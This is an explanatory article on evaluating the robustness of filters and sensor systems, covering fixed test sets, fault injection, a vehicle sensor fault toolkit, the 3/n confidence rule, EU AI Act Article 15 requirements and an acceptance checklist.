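Many evaluations use a *fixed test set*, a collection of known bogus inputs that testers run unchanged against each new version of a defence. Such a set can't adapt. The secretly retrained model would have looked fairly strong if testing had stopped at 35%. Similarly, Vassilev and colleagues note that new defences across the field often appear powerful until someone tries an attack that their designers didn't foresee. They want researchers who propose a defence to also try to break it, but acknowledge that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations tend to be less rigorous than they should be.

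Each input in a test set also counts only once, whereas an attacker repeats whatever works. A filter that catches 990 of 1,000 known bogus inputs scores 99%, but an attacker who finds one of the other ten can send it a million times, and the filter then catches almost nothing. Fixed sets are still useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, a tester adds an error of known size, starting at a known moment, to a recording from healthy sensors and runs the detection software on the result. The errors should include a constant bias, a slow drift and a frozen value. The tester also runs the software on the unchanged recording, where every alarm is false. On a live machine, software between the sensor and the controller can add the error, as long as someone can switch the error off immediately.

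The time taken to detect a fault means little without the size of the error when the alarm sounds. If a cold store's thermometer drifts by 0.02 degrees an hour and the alarm sounds after 60 hours, the thermometer is then 1.2 degrees off. If the food can tolerate an error of only 1 degree, the alarm came too late, although the drift would still be included in a simple count of detected faults. Recovery time runs from the alarm until the system has a correct temperature reading again.

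Injected faults are often tidier than real ones, which makes the detector look better than it is. A program simulates a frozen sensor by repeating exactly the same number, which is easy to detect, but a real vane stuck in ice may still produce a little electrical noise. Recordings also don't change in response to the system under test. If a car's software brakes because of an injected error, the recording still shows the car moving at its old speed. Recordings can therefore be used to test whether software detects a fault, but testing how the car then behaves requires a simulator or a real vehicle.

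### A toolkit for vehicle sensors

Such tests need realistic faults to inject. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, sort camera, lidar and radar faults by cause into hardware, environment, calibration, software and combinations of these. They also published a free toolkit with 94 routines that imitate the faults (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar). Most routines have four levels of severity, from mild to extreme.

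| Fault | How the toolkit imitates it |
|---|---|
| Bias | Rotates the radar image, as if the sensor pointed slightly to one side |
| Drift | Raises the severity in steps from mild to extreme, for example for an ageing laser |
| Frozen data | Repeats the last healthy camera image, lidar scan or radar scan |
| Delay | Delivers a camera image or lidar scan up to 0.8 seconds late |

The toolkit labels every altered frame with the fault, its severity and the affected part of the sensor, so a tester can measure detection times and count false alarms automatically. Detection time matters because a car at 72 km/h travels 16 metres in 0.8 seconds. The toolkit also saves the random seeds, so another team can recreate the same faults and compare detectors fairly.

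The toolkit alters finished images and scans to produce a fault's symptoms, without simulating the physics behind them. Possenti and colleagues haven't calibrated the severity levels against damaged sensors, so a "severe" fault may be milder or more severe than a real one. They demonstrate the faults on one frame per sensor and don't test any detector. For some of the lidar and radar pictures, they chose the one with the largest effect from 100 random patterns, which makes the faults look worse than they typically would.

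The toolkit applies at most one fault to each frame, although nine of its routines combine two causes, such as a cracked lens and condensation. It also handles each sensor's data separately, so a tester who wants to simulate faults that affect several sensors together would have to line them up by hand. Possenti and colleagues warn that redundancy may not be enough against such faults. A detector that passes can recognise the simulated symptoms, but the result can't be turned into a failure rate on the road because the toolkit doesn't reproduce how often each fault occurs.

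### How little a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ of them is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np} .$$

This falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. A clean record therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that

$$p < \frac{3}{n} .$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
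| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

If a test of $n$ cases produces no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. The survey company Prolific's detector wrongly flagged none of 124 people, so its true rate of wrong flags could still be as high as about 2.4%. A single failure raises the limit to about $4.7/n$.

The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand test refunds made from ten templates may reveal little more than ten refunds would. A thousand sensors that run without a fault for 3,000 hours provide three million sensor-hours, but if they all sat in a warm laboratory, the test doesn't show whether ice would make them fail.

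An attacker's trials aren't independent, because the attacker can repeat whatever worked. Suppose one bogus input in 10,000 gets through a filter. A test with 1,000 random bogus inputs has a 90% chance of finding none that get through, and the testers will then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%. An attacker with 100 accounts and 20 attempts a day on each needs about five days to find one that works. After that, the attacker sends the same input every time, and the failure rate is 100%. The search will take less time if the system's responses give hints.

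The $3/n$ rule therefore suits accidental faults and errors. For deliberate attacks, the work an attacker needs for a first success and the most damage they can do before someone notices are more informative.

### What rules and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measure it. They must also make the system "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults and, where appropriate, protect it against poisoned training data and adversarial inputs. If a system keeps learning after its release, they must reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs, as happened with the filter that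 learned to reject translated text.

The article contains no numerical thresholds and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

Providers of systems that are high-risk because of their use originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, and providers of those covered by EU product safety law a year later. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A model of system already on the market by its deadline can generally stay on sale without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

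The standards may eventually supply some of the missing detail. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for areas including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers who follow certain standards get a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities will assume the system complies with the parts of the law those standards cover. The draft cybersecurity standard was open for public comment until 14 July 2026, according to CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026). *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body DIN's page for the draft, says it is supposed to contain objective criteria for judging whether a protective measure is adequate.

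NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and does not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because this depends on the use. Vassilev and colleagues consider testing before release worthwhile because it can make attacks too difficult for many attackers. But most defences lack mathematical guarantees, so the researchers advise organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider other precautions too.

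For road vehicles, Possenti and colleagues match sensor faults to two international standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a lidar whose light detector is wearing out. ISO 21448 covers the limits of equipment that works as designed, such as a camera in fog. Both standards apply to a cracked lens that lets in moisture.

None of these documents sets a minimum goodput during a flood, a maximum share of bogus inputs accepted, or a maximum recovery time that would suit every system. A compliant provider may have measured all of these or none, so a buyer has to ask for the results.

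### An acceptance checklist

The operator should set the limits before testing starts, because it is tempting to relax them after seeing the results. The operator should also repeat the tests after any major change to the system.

| Measure | Test | Accept the system if |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine inputs lost | Load test | Goodput stays above the agreed minimum in the largest expected flood, and the filter loses few genuine inputs on a quiet day |
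| Bogus inputs accepted | Attack test | An adapting team needs more effort for a success than the success is worth, and caps keep the loss affordable |
| Time to detect | Attack test and fault injection | The alarm comes before the loss or the sensor error exceeds the limit, even with slow drift |
| False alarms | Unchanged recordings and ordinary traffic | Staff have time to investigate every alarm |
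| Time to recover | All three | The system returns to normal within the agreed time, including after the flood stops |
| Number of trials | Tests for accidental faults | $3/n$ is below the highest acceptable failure rate, and the trials cover the conditions of real use |
| Settings | All three | Every result comes from the settings that the system will use |
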